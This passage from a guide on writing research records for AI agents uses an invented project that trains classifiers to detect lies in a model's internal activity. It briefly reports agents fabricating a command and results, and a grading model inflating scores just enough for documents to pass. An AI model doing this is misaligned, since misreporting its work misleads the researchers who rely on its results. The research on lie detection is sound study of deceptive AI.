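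The group first trained the classifier on geography questions. It labelled 97% of new geography answers correctly but only 58% of answers about medicine, where guessing would get 50%. When the group trained it on six topics, its accuracy on topics it had never seen rose to 91%. The group's paper would probably cover this in one sentence: "Classifiers trained on a single topic generalized poorly, so we trained on six."

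An agent can't tell from this which topic the group tried, how badly the classifier did, or whether better data would have helped. It can't safely fill the gaps from the literature either, because results vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), classifiers trained on any one of five types of true and false statement worked well on the other four. Classifiers trained on sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please the user, did not work on those five types. Training on all the data together produced classifiers that worked on every type.

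### The method entry

The method entry lists what another group would need to reach 91%.

| Item | Value | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 18 of 32 | Within 1 point from layer 16 to 22; 70% at layer 8 |
| Position | Last token of the answer, before the marker that ends M8's turn | 74% one token later |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.1 | Within 1 point from 0.01 to 1 |
| Training data | 500 answers on each of six topics, half of them false | 84% with 100 per topic; nobody tried more than 500 |
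| Test data | 400 answers on each of two other topics, half of them false | Chemistry scores 4 points lower than sport |
| Runs | Five, with different random seeds | Scores range from 90% to 92% |
| Command | `python train.py --data v2 --layer 18 --seed 1` | Repeat with seeds 2 to 5 |

The right-hand column takes little time to write if the group has already made the comparisons, and most of its information isn't in the code. Using it, an agent that moves the classifier to a 48-layer model can start at the same relative depth, layer 27, and search layers 24 to 33. The agent can also see that the position needs more care than the penalty. Liu and colleagues require a note on sensitivity for every practical trick in an ARA, but nobody seems to have tested whether these notes help.

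A record that lists only settings would omit much of what is needed to reproduce the work. Liu and colleagues sorted 3,050 requirements for reproducing five papers and found that only 17.2% concerned hyperparameters, while 24.1% concerned which version of a method to run on which data and 18.5% concerned how to evaluate it.

Recording the exact command keeps a model from inventing one. *paper.json* (Canedo, 2026) describes a small trial in which an agent read a paper that named an evaluation framework and linked to its code but gave no command. The agent made up a plausible command that didn't exist. An agent with a companion file copied the right one. Canedo tried only five papers with one model, and treats the result as an illustration.

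Under the table, the group lists three things that nobody could learn from the code:

- In version 1 of the data, false answers were three words longer on average, so a classifier could do well by detecting length. Version 2 fixes this, but the code just loads the file.
- The training answers need M8's chat formatting. The group found this out after a week of poor scores on plain sentences.
- A student removed 212 answers in which M8 had declined to reply, using a script that no longer exists.

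*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gives some support to the note about formatting. It compares eight earlier classifiers, which differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on factual statements without chat formatting, and it can struggle with chats.

### The decision entry

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice, 12 March 2026 | Train one classifier on six topics |
| Rejected | A separate classifier for each topic; a simpler classifier that uses the average difference between true and false answers |
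| Reasons | Users will ask about topics that nobody listed in advance, which rules out separate classifiers. The simpler one scored 4 points lower on new topics. |
| Convenience | Six topics because the group already had answers labelled for six |
| What would reverse it | A use that covers only one topic, or a simpler classifier that comes within 1 point |

An agent would probably think of the simpler classifier by itself. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers of this kind generalized between some factual subjects. From the entry, the agent learns that the group tried it and how much less accurate it was. If speed matters more than 4 points of accuracy in the new project, the agent has a reason to choose it.

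The line about convenience may embarrass the group, but without it, an agent might assume the group had tested other numbers of topics and found six best.

### The dead-end entry

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A classifier trained on geography alone will recognise false answers on other topics |
| What the group ran | 20 runs on 3–5 March 2026: four amounts of data, from 500 to 4,000 answers, with five seeds each; layer 18 only |
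| Result | 97% on new geography answers; on medicine, 57% with 500 training answers and 58% with 4,000 |
| Suspected cause | The false answers named less familiar cities, so the classifier may have learned to detect unfamiliar names. Nobody has tested this. |
| Covers | M8 only; short factual answers in English; tested on medicine only |
| Confidence | 95% that this dataset is unsuitable; 60% that the suspected cause is right |
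| Raw output | `runs/2026-03-geography/`, all 20 logs |
| Retry if | Somebody has geography data in which true and false answers name equally familiar places. One run takes four minutes. |
| Does not show | That M8 has no general internal sign of falsehood |

The group gives two figures for its confidence, so an agent can work out whether a retry is worthwhile and see that the explanation is much less certain than the result. Wang's fixed list of outcomes includes "contradicted", "partial" and "inconclusive". Here the data contradict the hypothesis for this set of questions but are inconclusive about geography training in general.

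*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) supports the caution about causes. It shows that a classifier for truth can fail even though the truth can still be read from the model's activity. To find out what a classifier has learned, researchers need test cases for which the rival explanations predict different results. For this project, one such case is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which is false but names a famous city. Another is "The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud", which is true but obscure. A classifier that detects falsehood should flag only the first, and one that detects unfamiliar names should flag only the second. A few hundred such pairs would probably settle the question, so the group could add this test to the entry even if it has no time to run it.

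The last field of the table comes from Canedo, who recommends listing what a paper does not claim, with the most likely misreadings in mind. Successful results need this list too. In *Rift* (2026), a classifier trained on honest answers and lies about history perfectly separated honest answers from lies about geography and science. But the prompts shared a template, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the template. If all eight topics in the invented project use the same question format, the group should note next to the 91% that it hasn't tested other formats.

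### What to leave out

The record does not explain how a classifier works or what a layer is, because a capable model's training already covers both. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* advises writers to assume that Claude is already very smart and to check that each paragraph justifies its tokens. Its example cuts an instruction on reading PDF files from about 150 tokens to 50 by dropping the explanation of what a PDF is. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) describes a list of "gotchas", the points where the model has gone wrong before, as the most valuable content in any skill. This advice rests on one company's experience with its own models, but it agrees with the experiments on context files and skills.

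Smaller models know less, so a group that plans to use one should check whether the short version is enough. The amount of detail should also depend on how easily the work goes wrong. For example, the token position needs an exact instruction, but a range is enough for the layer, where a strict rule could stop an agent from finding a better layer.

The group should probably also leave out its list of promising ideas, or keep it in a separate, dated file. In Liu and colleagues' tests, such a list helped an older model but seems to have held back a newer one on two tasks. The group can also leave out the names of students who made mistakes, since they don't help an agent.

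Old entries need to be reviewed, and Canedo considers an outdated file worse than none. If M8's makers release a new version, the group should mark the method entry as untested on it. Some entries will become unnecessary as models improve, and Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* recommends rerunning tests to identify them. A test may show that a model no longer needs advice about chat formatting, though it will still need the log of the 20 runs.

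### Questions for an interview

A model can draft most of these entries by interviewing the researcher, but general questions may produce little of use. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and another model tried to predict their choices. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Choosing the most common answer would have scored 40.7%. In 85% of the wrong predictions that Su, Liu and Hu examined, the transcript contained nothing to distinguish the person's choice from the other options. The participants had described their values and habits, but these rarely showed which option they would choose in a particular dilemma.

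Su and colleagues recommend asking what people did in specific situations that resemble the decisions of interest. They haven't shown that this works, and their four fixed follow-up questions, which partly followed this approach, didn't improve the predictions. The dilemmas they used had no right answers and were unrelated to research. The interviews with surgeons are better evidence for asking specific questions, since the surgeons described more steps when prompted.

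For the invented project, the model would first read the code history and logs and pick about five decisions. Following the critical decision method, it would take them one at a time and ask questions such as these:

- On 5 March you stopped training on geography alone. What had you just seen?
- What score did you expect on medicine before you looked?
- The data file changed on 9 March but the code did not. What was wrong with the old file, and how did you notice?
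- Which option did you seriously consider but never run?
- If medicine had scored 75% instead of 58%, what would you have done next?
- What would a new student have got wrong here?
- Who else knows about this?

The last question is based on *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), which describes an agent that interviews employees about a company's data tables. The agent tracks what information is missing and asks questions to get it. When an employee mentions a colleague who probably knows more, the agent moves that person to the top of its list.

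The researcher should read the questions before answering and add any that are missing. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025), a model's questions were broadly as good as human ones, but its question about potential partners left out something an expert would have included. The model should wait for the researcher's answer before suggesting a reason, so that the record doesn't present the model's guess as the researcher's own account.

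A record should include the researcher's decisions as well as any explanations of them. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics, along with replies from a novice tutor and an expert. The model turned these examples into a list of steps for tutors. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then wrote their own replies using different sets of guidance. Those given the model's steps closed more of the gap between novices and experts than those given steps that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors.

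The improvement came mainly from better communication in the replies, which matters less in a research decision. But the study gives a group some reason to keep its rejected drafts and abandoned plans next to the final versions, because a model may find a pattern in the differences that the researcher can't describe.

### Testing the record on a fresh agent

People who know a project tend not to notice what its record lacks. An agent with no memory of the project can test the record because it has to rely on the text. Anthropic recommends a version of this test for skills, in which one copy of Claude helps write the instructions and another tries to use them. A research group could also ask the agent to make a prediction, to find out whether the record conveys the reasoning behind the work as well as the method.

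For the first part, the group removes the scores from a copy of the record and asks an agent to train the six-topic classifier and report its accuracy. Five runs take about 20 minutes. If the agent gets between 90% and 92%, the method entry is probably good enough. For a project that takes weeks to repeat, the group could use Liu and colleagues' less demanding check, which tests only whether a result goes in the same direction on a small amount of data.

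For the second part, another fresh agent receives only what the group had written by 5 March and predicts what it did next. Everything later has to be removed, including the final code, because the command that trains on six topics would give away the answer. Dated entries make it much easier to find what to remove.

The group should also run both parts with agents that have the paper or early code but no record. If those agents do just as well, the record adds nothing for these tasks. The results might look like this:

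| Problem | What the agent did | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Predicted that the group would collect more geography answers, because the draft gave only the final medicine score | Add the scores for 500 and 4,000 answers |
| Ambiguous wording | Got 74%, because "last token" could mean the marker that ends M8's turn | Name the token that comes after it |
| Hard to find | Missed the note on chat formatting, two links away from the main file | Move the note to the method entry |
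| Reasonable disagreement | Preferred the simpler classifier for its speed | None, if the agent had seen the group's reasons |

The main file should link directly to every other file, because Anthropic warns that Claude may read only the top of a file it reaches through another linked file. A model can help compare the agent's work with the original, but it should list the differences and not give an overall grade. The model that looked for planted errors in Liu and colleagues' 23 ARAs rounded up its average score for 17 of them, just enough for each to pass.

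In one such repair, recorded in their project log, the team put real code into a paper's ARA that had contained pseudocode, and an agent using the ARA went from completing one of ten tasks to completing all ten. A completed task still needs checking, though, because the ARA agent made up results on this same paper in the final comparison.

The group should test the repaired record on a different decision. In Canedo's trial, an agent without the companion file invented a meaning for one of the paper's terms. A later agent gave the right meaning, but by then Canedo had described the mistake in the paper, so the text contained the answer. Nobody has compared records repaired in this way with unrepaired ones on later research, so this test is sensible but has little evidence behind it.

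### Records of conceptual work

The group in the invented project also has to decide when a false answer counts as a lie, which they can't settle with a training run. Suppose M8 says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may have learned the wrong capital, it may be giving in to a user who insists on Sydney, or it may be playing a confused tourist in a story. The group thinks only the second case is a lie. The record should describe all three cases before it gives any definition, because an agent working on this question needs to know what makes it hard.

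| Definition of a lie | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| L1: a false answer | Rejected | Includes honest mistakes |
| L2: a false answer that M8's internal activity marks as false | Rejected | Includes the confused tourist |
| L3: L2, where M8 also presents the answer as its own view | In use | Unclear for a wrong option that M8 writes for a quiz |

The group should record rejected definitions, which are the dead ends of conceptual work. An agent that reads only L3 may suggest simplifying it by dropping the clause about M8's own view, which would turn it back into L2. The group should also write down what would count as progress, such as a new definition that sorts 20 agreed cases correctly without a special rule for fiction, or a case that L3 gets clearly wrong, and note that a new name for L3 would not count.

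Fixed labels such as L2 help an agent look up the exact wording. Canedo thinks a wrong definition does more damage than a wrong claim, because readers use the definition to interpret every other claim.

The group can also adapt the fresh-agent test by removing the confused tourist from the record, giving an agent L2, and asking it for counterexamples. If the agent finds a similar case, it has probably understood what the definition is for. If it finds nothing, the record may need more examples, or the agent may be weak at this kind of work.

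This form is based almost entirely on judgement. Liu and colleagues have not tested ARAs on theoretical research. *Knows* (Yu and Wang, 2026) proposes a format with entries for definitions, assumptions and open questions, and tests it in 14 disciplines, including philosophy. However, it tests only whether models can answer questions about a paper, not whether they can take its ideas further.

### Summaries that authors check

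Researchers who won't write a full record could still publish a short summary for machines. Parkinson (2026), in *Writing science that humans and machines can read*, proposes that every paper come with one. A model would draft the summary from the paper, stating what the authors studied, how they tested it and the main numbers, with links to any data. The authors would then correct it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly proposes that research by AI systems have one record for people and a linked one for machines.

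Parkinson leads a project that uses models to extract findings from papers about pesticides and bees. The models summarise well but sometimes confuse the species tested in a paper with species it only mentions. In papers with several experiments, they also match methods to the wrong results. An author can correct these mistakes once so that later readers don't have to.

Journals for negative results and earlier formats for structured papers both gave authors extra work without rewarding them, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026). Models can now do much of that work. Yu and Wang estimate that an author needs about 15 minutes to complete a summary from a generated template, and Canedo estimates that doing it by hand takes under an hour.

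Yu and Wang also tested what models gain from the summaries, using 140 questions about 20 papers. The smallest models answered 19–25% correctly from the PDFs and 47–67% from the summaries. Stronger models did about equally well with either but used fewer tokens with the summaries, which is probably the main benefit for a capable assistant. Yu and Wang's software checker finds missing fields and broken links but not wrong numbers, so the author's correction matters most.

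A summary of the invented project made from the paper would probably include M8, the six topics and the 91%, but not the 20 geography runs or the unfamiliar city names. Authors checking the draft will already have the project in mind, so journals could ask them to add one failed approach then.

### One spare hour

A researcher who has only an hour to write a record should probably use it to describe one approach that failed. The settings are usually still in the code, and a later model can improve the summary, but the researcher may be the only person who remembers why the approach failed.

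| Minutes | Task |
|---|---|
| 5 | Choose the failure that cost the most time and isn't in the paper |
| 20 | Answer a model's questions about it, with the logs open |
| 15 | Correct the draft, then add the date, the conditions and a link to the logs |
| 15 | Ask a fresh agent when it would retry the idea, and fix whatever it misunderstood |
| 5 | Save the file at the top of the project folder, under a title that another group might search for |

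This division of the hour is a judgement. A researcher with only five minutes could still write a useful note: "Training only on geography gave 58% on medicine (M8, 20 runs, March 2026). The false answers may have had less familiar names. Retry with names matched for familiarity."
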